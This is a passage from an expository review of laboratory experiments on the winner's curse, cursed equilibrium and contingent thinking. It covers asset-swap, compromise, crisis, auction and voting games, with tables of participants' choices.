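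Angrisani and colleagues went further and let every participant both buy and sell. They recruited 280 people at University College London, mainly undergraduates, to trade an asset worth up to 100 pence. Its value was the sum of two clues and random noise. Participants first spent 30 rounds learning how the clues related to the value. In each of the next 30 rounds, they received a clue and named one price at which they would buy and another at which they would sell. If one person's buying price was at least as high as another's selling price, the two traded at the midpoint.

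In the basic markets, trade only moved money from one person to another. In other markets, each party to a trade also received a 5 pence commission, which gave them an ordinary reason to trade. Comparing the two shows how much of the trade in the basic markets needs a special explanation. The table shows the percentage of possible pairs who traded in the first and last five rounds.

| Market | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 26–30 |
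|---|---|---|
| Little noise, no commission | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Little noise, commission | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| Much noise, no commission | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| Much noise, commission | 25.7% | 19.5% |
| Much noise, no commission, everyone sees both clues | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| Much noise, no commission, one side sees both clues | 23.5% | 11.5% |

At first, people traded about as readily without a commission as with one, which is strong evidence that they did not foresee the problem by reasoning alone. Trade without a commission then declined with experience, most when there was little noise.

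Some pairs trade even when nobody has private information to ignore, so a trade rate should not be compared with zero. In the markets where everyone saw both clues, 10% to 20% of pairs traded throughout. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that people disagreed about how the clues determined the value, made errors, or traded because they had nothing else to do. By the last 15 rounds, the amount of trade in the comparable market with private clues was not significantly different from the amount when everyone saw both clues. Much of the trade that remained after participants gained experience therefore probably did not come from neglecting what the other side knew.

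### Six decisions about one swap

A trade rate alone doesn't show how much trade each kind of mistake causes. To separate the mistakes, Magnani and Oprea asked people to make six decisions about Ann and Ben's swap game, which has $10 and $2 assets, a $2 fee and signals that are right 70% of the time.

They considered three shortcuts that could lead Ann to agree when she should not. She might choose with some random error. She might give her own signal more weight than Ben's, although both are equally reliable. Or she might ignore what Ben's agreement reveals about his signal.

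In two of the decisions, participants saw only their own signal, as in the original game. In the other four, they also saw the other person's signal, so they had nothing left to infer from an agreement. Everyone answered for each possible combination of signals.

| Ann's news about her asset | Ben's news about his asset | What could lead Ann to agree | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Hidden | Any of the three shortcuts | 66% |
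| Bad | Bad | Noise, or overweighting her own signal | 32% |
| Good | Hidden | Noise | 10–20% |
| Good | Bad | Noise | 10–20% |
| Good | Good | Noise | 10–20% |
| Bad | Good | Sound reasoning, since a swap would favour her | Not informative |

In the last case Ben should refuse, so Ann's answer ought not to affect anything and says little about how she reasons.

The most informative comparison is between the top two rows. A sensible Ben agrees only if he has had bad news too, and his bad news cancels out Ann's. The second row describes that same situation but shows Ann his signal. The fall from 66% to 32% is therefore the effect of Ann no longer having to work out what Ben's agreement means.

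Someone who agreed in the second row may have done so by accident or because she trusted her own bad news more than Ben's. Magnani and Oprea compared this with the opposite case, in which both people had good news. The signals cancel out there too, but anyone who overweights her own signal will keep her asset. Agreement was 14 percentage points higher when Ann's signal favoured swapping than when Ben's did.

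They used these comparisons to estimate how many participants relied on each shortcut. The lower figures leave out people whose behavior another shortcut could also explain, and the upper figures include them.

| Shortcut | Estimated share of participants |
|---|---|
| Skipping the inference from the other's agreement | 33% to 54% |
| Imprecise choice | 33% |
| Overweighting one's own signal | 14% to 32% |

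The shares overlap because many people used more than one shortcut. A third of participants count as imprecise because they agreed in at least one of the three decisions where only noise can explain agreeing. Most of them agreed in just one, and only five people agreed in all three, which looks more like occasional slips than a misunderstanding of the game. The other two shortcuts were slightly more common among participants who never agreed in those three decisions than in the whole sample, so noise does not account for them.

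Two findings cast doubt on the idea that some people ignored what agreement revealed because they thought others were too careless for it to mean anything. First, if Ben agrees after bad news 66% of the time, Ann breaks even only if he also agrees after good news about 27% of the time. People agreed after good news only 10% to 20% of the time, so agreeing after bad news still lost about a third of a dollar on average. Second, Magnani and Oprea had asked participants how many puzzles in a reasoning test they expected another person to solve. Those who expected the highest scores ignored what agreement revealed just as often. This measure is indirect, since someone can be good at puzzles and still pay little attention to a trading game.

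Participants who scored above average on the same test were, if anything, slightly more likely to agree after bad news. Those who answered every question about the rules correctly on the first attempt behaved much like everyone else. Magnani and Oprea take this to mean that people may be deliberately saving effort rather than reaching the limit of their abilities.

Participants had little reason to put in effort. The experiment ran online with 250 people recruited through Prolific and took an average of 13 minutes. Participants received about $6, and one in five also received a bonus based on one randomly chosen task. If each of the twelve tasks was equally likely to be chosen, losing a third of a dollar in one game reduced a participant's expected payment by about half a cent. Low stakes can make people careless, but carelessness should also have led them to agree in cases where only noise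 could explain agreement, and agreement was far less common there. The results with higher stakes in the betting game also suggest that larger payments might not have changed much.

Risk aversion cannot explain these choices, because a swap exchanges one risky asset for an equally risky one. Magnani and Oprea prove that no one who prefers more money to less trades in equilibrium, however much they dislike risk or losses.

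They also fitted a single model containing all three shortcuts to the data. It estimated χ, the degree of cursedness, at 1, the value at which participants completely ignore what the other's agreement reveals. The standard error was 0.40, so values well below 1 remain plausible. In the model, skipping the inference alone would make everyone agree after bad news, and noise alone would make about half agree. Overweighting alone would not be enough, because Ann would have to treat her own signal as equal to 1.6 of Ben's to want to swap, and the estimate was about 1.4.

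The same model predicts that agreement would fall by only about six percentage points if people began making the inference they skip and nothing else changed. They would still choose noisily, favour their own signals and expect noise from others, which makes another person's agreement less informative. This prediction seems at odds with the experiment, where showing people the other signal halved the rate of agreement. But seeing the signal, unlike learning to infer it, also removes any doubt about whether the other person is agreeing by mistake.

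### Overconfidence

A popular explanation of heavy trading in financial markets is that traders are overconfident in their own information. To test this, Magnani and Oprea repeated the six decisions with signals whose accuracy depended on skill, measured by how many of six puzzles the participant would later solve. The signal was right half the time for a participant who solved none, and each correct answer added seven percentage points, up to 92%.

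When Ann's and Ben's bad news cancelled out, 50% agreed to swap, compared with 32% before. People behaved as if they trusted their own signals more, as overconfident people would. They were also overconfident on average. Before deciding whether to trade, 40% predicted they would solve more puzzles than the other person and only 22% predicted they would solve fewer.

But those who rated themselves further above the other person did not put more weight on their own signals. The estimated relationship was close to zero and far from statistically significant. Magnani and Oprea conclude that a signal people earn by their own skill stands out more, which makes them overweight it whether or not they think it is better. Without the predictions, the rise from 32% to 50% would have looked like a clear case of overconfidence. They had pointed to overconfidence themselves after an earlier experiment,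 in which they had not asked people what they believed.

In this test, the extra trade did not track stated confidence, but the test has limits. Each participant gave one whole number for themselves and one for the other person, which is a coarse measure of confidence, and measurement error tends to hide real relationships. The experiment was also short and involved strangers, and people had little invested in being right. Skill-based signals made little difference to the main result. When the other signal was hidden, about as many people agreed as before, since most had already been willing to swap for other reasons.

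### Proposing to a partner

The same inference matters when people choose partners instead of assets, although a match, unlike a bet, can benefit both sides. Suppose that a possible partner is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20 to you, that staying alone is worth 50, and that being turned down leaves you no worse off. Suppose also that poor partners accept everyone, while good ones accept only some proposals. If good partners accept 20% of the time, a partner who accepts you is worth only about 33 on average, which is less than staying alone, even though the average possible partner is worth 60. Proposing is better than staying alone only if good partners accept more than 60% of the time.

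A proposer who judges partners by the average misses this threshold, because she thinks choosier partners only mean more rejections, which carry no penalty. If she worked out who would accept her, she would stop proposing once the good partners became too choosy.

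## Choosing to fight or compromise with hidden strength

In the compromise game, both players must agree to the safe outcome, and either can force a fight, whereas swapping, betting or pairing up requires both people to agree to something risky. Agreeing to the safe outcome suggests weakness, because strong players have less reason to avoid a fight. A player who considers what the other side's agreement would reveal should therefore become more willing to fight.

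*The Compromise Game* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2009) introduces the problem with an example of two nations. Each prefers conquering the other to living in peace, and peace to losing. The stronger one wins any war, and peace lasts only if neither attacks. If the nations knew each other's strength, the stronger would always attack. In theory, hiding their strengths does not prevent war, even if winning is only slightly better than peace and losing is a catastrophe. A lawsuit is similar because each side has private information about its case, and either can refuse to settle and go to trial.

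### Why everyone should fight

In the simplest version, each player privately learns their own strength, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Each then chooses to fight or compromise. If both compromise, each receives M, an amount between 0 and 1. If either fights, the stronger player gets 1 and the weaker gets 0.

Suppose Ben fights when his strength is above some cutpoint c and compromises when it is below. Ann's choice matters only if Ben compromises, since otherwise they fight whatever she does. In those cases his strength lies between 0 and c, so if her strength s is also below c, she beats him with probability s/c. Fighting is worth more to her than M when

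s > M × c.

Her cutpoint should therefore be lower than his, and by the same reasoning his should be lower than hers. When M = 0.5, if Ben always compromised, Ann should fight when her strength is above 0.5. If Ben expects that, he should fight above 0.25, so Ann should fight above 0.125, and after seven steps the cutpoint is below 0.01. Only a cutpoint of zero is a best reply to itself, so in equilibrium every player above the lowest strength fights. At M = 0.9, where peace is nearly as good as winning, the equilibrium is the same, but players need 44 steps of this reasoning to get below 0.01.

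The result does not depend on these numbers. Suppose both players sometimes compromised in equilibrium, and consider the strongest Ann who would do so. If she were at least as strong as every Ben who compromises, she would win every fight that her choice could cause, so she would fight. Some Ben who compromises must therefore be stronger than her. By the same argument, some Ann who compromises must be stronger than the strongest such Ben, which contradicts the assumption that the first Ann was the strongest. The proof requires only that players prefer winning to compromise and compromise to losing. It holds for any distribution of strengths, even if the players' strengths are related, and for players who dislike risk.

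### What the students did

An earlier version of the paper, Carrillo and Palfrey (2008), describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited 56 Princeton students, who each played 40 rounds. In every round the computer gave them a new partner and a new strength from 1 to 100. Winning paid 57 cents and losing paid 3 cents. Compromise paid 30 cents in some sessions and 24 cents in others, equivalent to M = 0.50 and M = 0.39. In 20 rounds both players chose at the same time. In the other 20, one player chose first and the other saw that choice before choosing. After each round, players learned their partner's strength.

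The table shows how often participants fought and the median of their estimated cutpoints. The last column shows the cutpoint that would have earned the most, given how the other participants played.

| Position | M | Share who fought | Median cutpoint | Most profitable cutpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 0.50 | 57% | 45.5 | 26 |
| Both choose at once | 0.39 | 66% | 37.5 | 17 |
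| First mover | 0.50 | 54% | 42 | 18 |
| First mover | 0.39 | 59% | 42.5 | 15 |
| Second mover, after a compromise | 0.50 | 57% | 38 | 26 |
| Second mover, after a compromise | 0.39 | 64% | 36 | 18 |

Theory predicts that everyone fights, but in some sessions both players compromised nearly a quarter of the time. Hidden strength therefore allowed some pairs to avoid a fight.

The students understood part of the problem but set their cutpoints too high. Over 97% of their choices fitted a consistent cutpoint. Almost nobody fought with a strength below 20, and almost everybody fought above 60 or 70, depending on M. They fought more when compromise paid less, as people weighing the alternatives would.

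Players can miss a cutpoint of zero only by going too high, as with a best bid of zero in the takeover game. The most profitable cutpoints are a better benchmark because players can miss them in either direction. Of the estimated cutpoints, 73% were too high by at least five points and 7% were too low by that much. This imbalance is weak evidence by itself, because random choice would have produced figures of about 75% and 15%. But random choice would also have put 40% of cutpoints above 60, and very few were that high.

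The students had little money at stake. If everyone else used the median cutpoint, a player who also used it earned only about 1.4 cents less per round than she could have, compared with average earnings of about 30 cents. Such small losses help explain why people did not correct the error, but not why they chose those cutpoints.

Experience did not remove the error either. Between the first and last ten rounds of each version, the share who fought rose in four of the six positions and fell in the other two, and it never went much above 70%.

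Second movers have an easier task because they do not have to imagine that the other player has compromised. They set lower cutpoints than first movers, by 4 points in one case and 6.5 in the other. They also fought more, but the difference was only marginally significant after allowing for the strengths players received. Even after seeing the other player compromise, most second movers were far from the most profitable cutpoint.

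### A cutpoint equal to the price of peace

A fully cursed player (χ = 1) treats a rival who compromises as an average rival. She therefore expects to win with a probability equal to her own strength, and fights when her strength is above M. Her predicted cutpoint is 50 in one set of sessions and 39 in the other. When both players chose at the same time, the median cutpoints were 45.5 and 37.5.

For a partly cursed player, the perceived chance of winning is a mixture. If everyone uses the same cutpoint c, a player whose strength is exactly c is certain to beat a rival who compromises. She puts this chance at χ × c + (1 − χ), because only the uncursed part of her belief takes the compromise into account. She is indifferent when this equals M, which gives

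c = 1 − (1 − M)/χ.

If χ is at or below 1 − M, the cutpoint is zero and the player always fights. At M = 0.5, half-cursed players (χ = 0.5) would therefore behave exactly like fully rational ones. Matching the students' median cutpoints of 45.5 and 37.5 requires χ of about 0.92 and 0.98, respectively, so cursedness can explain their choices only if they ignored nearly all of what a counterpart's agreement reveals.

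A level-1 player, who believes that the rival is tossing a coin, also fights above M, so the close match is equally good evidence for that belief. Neither model can explain why many participants compromised with strengths above M, which no value of χ allows. Carrillo and Palfrey therefore combined cursedness with the random errors of quantal response equilibrium. They compared this hybrid with quantal response alone and with the cognitive hierarchy model, in versions where players choose among cutpoints.

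One measure of a model's fit is the geometric average of the probabilities it gives to the 1,901 choices people made. Tossing a coin would score 50%.

| Model | Estimate | Average probability of the actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive hierarchy | 0.5 steps of reasoning on average | 70% |
| Quantal response equilibrium | Errors only | 71% |
| Cursedness with random errors | χ = 0.85 | 73% |

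Over so many choices, a gap of two percentage points is large by the usual statistical standards, but the choices all came from 56 people and are not independent. Most of the hybrid's advantage comes from the sessions with M = 0.39. When M was 0.50 and players moved in turn, the cognitive hierarchy model did about as well as the hybrid.

The cognitive hierarchy model has a more basic problem. An average of half a step of reasoning, compared with about 1.5 in many other games, implies that 61% of players do not reason about the rival at all. In the model, these players choose a cutpoint at random, so it predicts that about a quarter of all cutpoints will be above 60. It also predicts that the remaining players will cluster at a few cutpoints, but the actual cutpoints were spread smoothly.

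Unlike the cognitive hierarchy model, quantal response correctly predicts that second movers will fight more than first movers and respond more sharply to their own strength. A first mover's mistake doesn't affect her payoff if the rival goes on to fight, while a second mover who has seen a compromise knows that her choice will count. Quantal response assumes that players make an error less often when it would reduce their payoff more, so second movers should make fewer errors. But quantal response alone predicts too much fighting by weak players, who hardly ever fought.

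### Why fairness is a poor explanation

A liking for equal splits, as standard models of fairness describe it, does not explain why participants fought when strong and compromised when weak. Carrillo and Palfrey point out that these models make all-or-nothing predictions in this game. A player who dislikes coming out ahead so much that she prefers an equal split to winning should compromise at every strength. A player who dislikes it less than that still ranks winning above compromise and compromise above losing, so the cutpoints unravel to zero as before. The same two possibilities apply to a player who cares about the other's earnings.

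People who return favours should answer a compromise with a compromise, but second movers fought slightly more than first movers. When M was 0.39, two players who compromised gave up 20% of the total money a fight would have paid them. Compromising did almost nothing to make their earnings more equal, because each player drew a new strength every round and luck evened out over time.

Fairness might contribute alongside a missed inference, but there is no sign that a dislike of unequal outcomes or of risk had a strong effect. Either would lead a fully cursed player to fight only at strengths well above M, and the median cutpoints were mostly below M.

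### Who can force a fight

Missing this inference makes people too peaceful in this game, but too warlike under a different rule about who can start a fight. Suppose that strengths are again spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that peace gives each side 0.5. War gives the stronger side 1 and the weaker side 0, minus 0.1 for each. A fully cursed player with strength s expects s − 0.1 from a war, so she wants to fight when s is above 0.6 under either rule.

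If either side can start a war, peace requires two players below 0.6. That happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of pairs, so 64% fight. A rational player considers only the rivals who hold back. If they are the ones below c, she beats them with probability s/c and fights when

s/c − 0.1 > 0.5, or s > 0.6c.

Her cutpoint is always lower than her rival's, so both fall to zero and every pair goes to war.

Now suppose that war needs both sides to stand firm, and that peace on the same terms follows if either backs down. Two cursed players fight only if both are above 0.6, which happens in 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of pairs. For a rational player, the choice matters only against a rival who stands firm. If those rivals are the ones above c, a player who is also above c beats them with probability (s − c)/(1 − c), and she stands firm when

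s > c + 0.6(1 − c).

If a rival stands firm only with a strength above 0.6, a player needs a strength above 0.84 to stand firm against them. A rival who knows this needs more than 0.936, and the same reasoning repeats until nobody stands firm.

| | Either side can start a war | Both must stand firm |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival's choice suggests | The rival is weak | The rival is strong |
| Pairs at war, rational players | 100% | 0% |
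| Pairs at war, fully cursed players | 64% | 16% |
| Average payoff, rational players | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Average payoff, fully cursed players | 0.44 | 0.48 |

When either side can start a war, two cursed players do better on average than two rational ones, because their mistake reduces their losses from fighting. Each would still gain by correcting her own mistake if the other did not.

Fey and Ramsay proved a result similar to the prediction of no war for international relations in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007). Rational leaders cannot end up at war because both sides expect to do well, provided that war is wasteful, both sides must choose it and either can opt for a settlement instead. Historians and political scientists often explain wars by this mutual optimism. The paper's example is a bet on which of two players has rolled the higher die, where each sees only their own and both pay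 a small fee to play. People who considered only their own roll would accept with a 4 or more, but rational players refuse even with a 6, by the same reasoning as in the betting game.

A state can rarely keep peace on the existing terms by declining to fight, since a rival who wants war can attack. Fey and Ramsay chose their assumption to isolate the effect of optimism, without supposing it fits every crisis. In *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* (2019), they let either side start a war, and one of their examples shows that the direction of the error depends on more than who can start it.

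In that example, each country has one of three equally likely types. Type A can attack with a new weapon such as poison gas, type B has only a defence against it, and type C has neither. An A beats a C 90% of the time but beats a B only 30% of the time, and all other pairs are evenly matched. Peace is worth 0.5, and war costs each side less than 1/15. A B wins 57% of its wars on average, so it seems to gain by fighting. But in equilibrium every A attacks, so a rival that holds back must be a B or a C. Against either, a B has an even chance of winning and would lose the cost of the war. A rational B therefore stays at peace, and war breaks out in five of the nine possible pairings. A fully cursed B would fight, and war would break out in eight. Here cursedness makes countries too warlike even though either side can start a war, because the rivals a B does best against, the As, attack anyway.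 In the compromise game, by contrast, greater strength helps against every rival, so the countries that hold back are always the easiest to beat.

Whether the inference matters also depends on what each side is hiding. If a country's private information is its own cost of fighting, its rival needs to predict how often it will fight but not which types will, because the rival's expected gain from war is the same against all of them. A cursed player predicts those frequencies correctly, so she makes no mistake. Hidden strength is different because it affects what a war is worth to both sides.

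### What people believe after an opponent's move

In the compromise game, researchers have to infer players' beliefs from their choices. Tingley and Wang (2010) asked players for their beliefs directly in *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, where 96 undergraduates played a game modeled on a simplified international crisis.

One player decides whether to challenge the other. If she does, the other can concede or resist, and if he resists, she can fight or back down. She lost 0.3 by backing down in some sessions and 0.1 in others. Each player has a hidden type, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with an average of zero. A fight gives each player 0.5 plus their own type, so players with higher types gain more from fighting. After seeing an opponent's move, participants guessed the opponent's type and earned more for accurate guesses.

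| Opponent's move | Actual average type, high cost | Average guess, high cost | Actual average type, low cost | Average guess, low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenged | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Did not challenge | −1.87 | −1.44 | −1.80 | −1.16 |
| Resisted | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Conceded | −1.88 | −1.36 | −1.93 | −1.19 |

Participants moved their guesses in the right direction after every kind of move but, except after a challenge, stopped between 23% and 38% short of the true average. If we read that shortfall as a value of χ, it is far below the 0.85 that Carrillo and Palfrey estimated from choices. Having already seen the opponent's move does not seem to explain the difference, because second movers in the compromise game had seen it too, and their median cutpoints correspond to a χ of roughly 0.8 when M was 0.50 and 0.9 when it was 0.39.

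The averages also combine two kinds of response. After an opponent conceded, about a third of participants' guesses were exactly zero, the average before any move. The remaining guesses must have averaged about −2.0 in the high-cost sessions and −1.8 in the low-cost ones, close to the true values of −1.88 and −1.93. So the shortfall came largely from guesses that did not reflect the move at all. In the swap game, Magnani and Oprea similarly estimated that between a third and a half of participants skipped the inference.

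Some of the zeros may reflect indifference, because the guess did not affect what the challenger did next. After a concession the game was over, and after resistance her payoff from fighting depended only on her own type. But a player deciding whether to resist a challenge had to judge how likely the challenger was to fight, and guesses at that point were about right or slightly too high. Tingley and Wang note that beliefs were closest to theory where they mattered for a choice. They also suggest that some players with low types challenged anyway, which would have lowered the true average and made the guesses look less cautious than they were.

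These results count against the idea that people have no sense of what an opponent's move reveals. But asking for a guess may have prompted some of them to think about it, and nothing in the compromise game did that. The experiments also differ in that an opponent's type matters in this crisis game only because it helps predict what he will do, as with a private cost of war, whereas in the compromise game it determines who wins.

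Bargaining can also break down for reasons other than hidden information. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, compared hidden information with the commitment problem, which arises when a side that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. In the laboratory, the commitment problem sharply increased conflict. Where power was about to shift, adding private information made no significant difference to how often people fought. This is a reason not to assume that misreading an opponent's move is the main cause of conflict when power is shifting, although the result does not show how people interpret such moves.

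## Whether the cause is beliefs about others or hypothetical reasoning

In Tingley and Wang's crisis game, players who had seen an opponent's move usually had a fair idea of what it revealed. People do worse in the swap, takeover and betting games, where they have to choose before they know what the other side will do. They must imagine the other side agreeing and work out what that would mean. Researchers disagree about which of these two steps people get wrong.

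In one account, which covers both cursed equilibrium and level-k models, the cause is people's beliefs about others. Crawford and Iriberri used level-k reasoning in 2007 to explain overbidding in auctions. In the rival account, the cause is a failure of contingent thinking, which is reasoning about what would be true if some event happened. A buyer may know exactly how owners decide, but when she chooses her bid she doesn't consider what would be true if the owner accepted it.

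If the mistake comes from misjudging others, it should disappear when there is nobody to misjudge or when everyone knows the rule the other side follows. If it comes from trouble reasoning about events that have not happened yet, knowing the rule should not help much, but seeing the event happen should.

### Bidding for face-down cards

Charness and Levin ran the takeover game with no seller and never mentioned one in the instructions. Participants saw 100 cards on a screen, each with a value, then clicked to turn them over and shuffle them. They named a bid and picked a card, and gained or lost what a buyer in the original game would have for the same bid on a company of that value.

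The 388 participants played 60 rounds each, some after brief instructions and others after fuller ones with more worked examples. The table shows how often they bid more than the best bid. Ranges cover groups that played the versions in different orders.

| Values on the cards | Best bid | Bids above the best, brief instructions | Bids above the best, fuller instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number from 0 to 99 | 0 | 69–92% | 60–74% |
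| Only 0 or 99 | 0 | 51–70% | 41–62% |
| Every number from 20 to 119 | 40 | 83% | 88% |
| Only 20 or 119 | 20 | 47% | 41% |

In the first two versions, every bid above zero loses money on average, so people who bid more than zero fell into the winner's curse even though there was no other person to misjudge.

This does not fully rule out cursedness. Eyster and Rabin also offer a looser reading of their model, in which people see that higher bids succeed more often but never think through why. Someone could make that mistake with cards. The average bid on the cards from 0 to 99 was between 29 and 39, close to the 37.5 that a fully cursed buyer would bid and well below the roughly $55 that people bid in the experiment by Ball and colleagues. Perhaps people bid more in that experiment because they pictured an owner who wanted a fair price, although the two experiments also differed in other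 ways.

The cards worth 0 or 99 test the looser reading. A fully cursed buyer expects any card she wins to be worth 74.25 to her, one and a half times the average value. She expects to earn about 37 by bidding 0, which wins half the cards, and to lose about 25 by bidding 99, which wins them all. She therefore makes the correct bid, 0, for the wrong reason. A buyer who thinks acceptance is random also bids 0, because a higher bid would only cost more. Neither model can explain why so many people bid more than 0.

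Most of them bid 99. Bids of 0, 99 or 100 made up 83% of the total after brief instructions and 91% after fuller ones, so people could see that a bid between 0 and 99 costs more than a bid of zero without winning any more cards. But they failed to notice that a bid of 99 is equally likely to lose 99 or gain 49.5. Someone with this partial insight who bids 99 on the simpler cards loses about 25 a round, while someone who naively bids 68 on the cards from 0 to 99 loses about 12.

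The lotteries that about 80% of people got right offered the same gambles as these simpler cards. The share was 85% for the lotteries matching the cards worth 0 or 99 and 75% for those matching the cards worth 20 or 119. The lottery sheet listed the possible gains and losses side by side, whereas in the card game participants had to work them out by imagining each card their bid might win. The comparison is imperfect because people chose among the lotteries only once but bid on the cards many times.

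### Making the event real

Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, describe experiments that kept the other side's decision rule the same and changed only how much hypothetical reasoning people had to do. Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019) used a company that was equally likely to be worth 20 or 120 to its owner and was worth 50% more to the buyer. A computer sold the company whenever the price was at least its value to the owner.

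| Offer | Company worth 20 | Company worth 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Gain 10 | No sale |
| 120 | Lose 90 | Gain 60 |

Only about 20% of participants chose the best price given their attitude to risk. The researchers also paid participants to write advice for later ones. Those who had offered 120 tended to mention the possible gain of 60 and leave out the possible loss of 90.

In another version both companies existed, and the buyer made a single offer to both. An offer of 120 bought both and lost 30 for certain, while an offer of 20 gained 10 for certain. The researchers adjusted the payoffs to keep the stakes the same. The share of people who chose correctly more than doubled, and most of the advice now mentioned both companies. Better beliefs about the seller cannot explain the improvement, because the computer followed the same rule in both versions. Easier arithmetic cannot explain it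 either, because comparing a gain of 60 with a loss of 90 is equally easy in both.

The buyer in that experiment needs to keep two possibilities in mind. In a voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa, participants instead need to set aside the cases where their choice makes no difference. The participant and two computers vote on the color of a ball drawn from a jar of seven red balls and three blue ones, and she wins a prize if the majority is right. She knows that one computer always votes red and that the other sees the ball and votes for its true color. If the ball is red, both computers vote red, so her vote matters only if the ball is blue. Voting blue therefore wins every time, while voting red wins 70% of the time. Only about 15% of people voted blue.

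In a slightly different version from 2014, participants saw how the computers had voted before they voted themselves. About three quarters then voted correctly when their vote counted, and almost all recognised when it did not. When the same people later voted without seeing the computers' votes, only about 20% voted correctly, even after that practice. Around half of the participants could therefore interpret a vote they had seen but not one they had to imagine.

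An auction with a falling price gives bidders some of the same help. Levin, Peck and Ivanov (2015), in *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning*, had groups of six bid for an item of uncertain value. Each bidder received an estimate of the value that could be up to 24 too high or too low. A bidder whose estimate is the highest of the six should lower it by about 17.

In the live version, the price fell on a screen until somebody stopped it and bought the item, so anyone still waiting knew that nobody else had bid yet. In the silent version, the price kept falling until everyone had bid, and only then did people learn who had won. There was also an ordinary sealed-bid auction. A given bidding plan produces the same result in all three, so cursed equilibrium, level-k and quantal response equilibrium each predict the same bids across the three auctions.

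| | Live clock | Silent clock | Sealed bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner's average loss, in experimental currency | 2.4 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Participants bankrupt by the end | 26% | 40% | 38% |

The live clock reduced losses but did not eliminate them. The suspense of watching a clock does not seem to explain the reduction, because bids did not differ between the formats when bidders knew exactly what the item was worth to them.

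### Difficulties when nobody else's information matters

Unlike showing people the computers' votes, rewording the question gives them no new information, but it can also help. In the reworded voting problem, participants read that the computers' color would win if the computers agreed, and then chose a vote for the case in which the computers disagreed. The share of correct votes rose from 15% to 54%.

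Esponda and Vespa (2023), in *Contingent Thinking and the Sure-Thing Principle*, used this kind of rewording in five problems with 1,164 participants. In each problem, the choice affects the payoff in some cases but not in others. The researchers asked people to choose for the cases where it does.

One of the problems is an auction in which each bidder knows what the item is worth to them and the winner pays the second-highest bid. People often bid above their own value, although the only extra wins this brings are at a loss. Nobody else's information about the item matters, so a cursed player's neglect of that information can't explain the overbidding.

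Another problem involves no other person. A jar contains 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or blue in unknown proportions. One option pays $10 if a ball drawn from the jar is red or blue, and the other pays $10 if it is yellow or blue. Both pay the same if the ball is blue, so it is natural to ignore that case and choose between red and yellow. But when the researchers asked people to choose only for the case where the ball is not blue, 42% gave a different answer than they gave to the original question.

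The rewording cut violations of the standard principles of rational choice by about half in four of the five problems. In the fifth, a choice between gambles known as the Allais paradox, it made about as many people inconsistent as consistent. In the voting and auction problems, one choice is at least as good as any other whatever happens, so choosing something else is clearly a mistake. The answers about the jar are harder to interpret, because nobody has directly tested whether people want to ignore the blue case.

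With a third wording, used in two of the problems, people learned that their choice would matter only in certain cases but were not asked to choose as if one of those cases had occurred. This produced no significant improvement, so the difficulty is not just failing to notice when a choice counts. People seem to need to imagine themselves in the situation before they can reason about it.

### Measuring both difficulties

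So far the evidence favours difficulty with contingent thinking as the cause, but it doesn't show that beliefs about others are unimportant. Koch and Penczynski (2015), in *The Winner's Curse: Conditional Reasoning & Belief Formation*, removed the need for contingent thinking and the need to form beliefs about others, first separately and then together. Two people bid for an item of unknown value. One of them privately sees a figure 3 above the value and the other a figure 3 below it, but neither knows which they have. If both bid the figure they see, the one with the higher figure wins and pays 3 too much. If a bidder's opponent bids his own figure, her best bid is 5.99 below hers. She then wins only when she has the higher figure, and makes 2.99.

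Koch and Penczynski rewrote the rules so that people didn't have to work out what winning means. Participants learned the item's two possible values, which were 6 apart. They were told that if the two bids were less than 6 apart, chance would pick the winner, who would get the item at its lower value. The researchers replaced the opponent with a computer and told participants the simple rule it followed, so that they didn't have to guess what an opponent would do. In the original auction, the computer bid its own figure.

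| Share of winners who lost money | Original auction | Rewritten rules |
|---|---|---|
| Human opponent | 61% | 32% |
| Computer with a known rule | 45% | 13% |

Each change helped on its own, and together they removed most of the losses. Koch and Penczynski conclude that working out what winning implies is at least as big an obstacle as forming beliefs about an opponent. Participants in these groups faced a person before the computer, so practice may account for some of the gain from top to bottom. A separate group that started with the computer also bid less than people who started with a human opponent, but the difference was smaller.

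Some people apparently had trouble even working out what a human opponent would do. In the original auction, 27 of 50 participants found a near-best reply to the computer, whose rule they knew, but 17 of those 27 had earlier, when playing a person, made a bid that could never do better than some lower one.

Two other experiments weaken the idea that false beliefs about opponents explain most of the error. Koch and Penczynski report that Ivanov, Levin and Niederle (2010) used a partly computerized game and found many bids that mistaken beliefs could not explain. In an experiment by Nagel and colleagues (2025), people bid against computer players that copied their own past behavior. Someone whose own bids depended on their information would find it hard to believe that such an opponent's bids did not. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, count the results as evidence against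 taking the beliefs in cursed equilibrium literally.

These designs do not separate cursedness from a pure failure of contingent thinking. Koch and Penczynski's rewritten rules remove private information, so a cursed bidder would improve too. Someone who bids badly against a computer with a known rule may not see that its bids depend on its information, or may see this but forget that she wins only when its figure is lower than hers.

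Louis (2025), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking and the Winner's Curse*, designed a game to separate beliefs about others from hypothetical reasoning. A barrel of ten apples is equally likely to be good, meaning all ten apples are good, or bad, meaning one to nine are bad. A computer and a participant each draw an apple, look at it and put it back, and then accept or reject the barrel. The participant knows that the computer has priority and accepts only after drawing a good apple. She can therefore get the barrel only if the computer has drawn a bad apple, which proves that the barrel is bad. She earns 100 points if she gets a good barrel or avoids a bad one, so she should always reject.

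After drawing a good apple, people correctly rejected the barrel 31% of the time when they chose at the same moment as the computer, and 60% of the time when they had already seen the computer reject it. Louis sorted the 97 participants by how they behaved in the two situations. Thirty mostly followed their own apple in both, 32 mostly rejected in both, and 30 mostly rejected only after seeing the computer do so. The other five seemed to choose at random.

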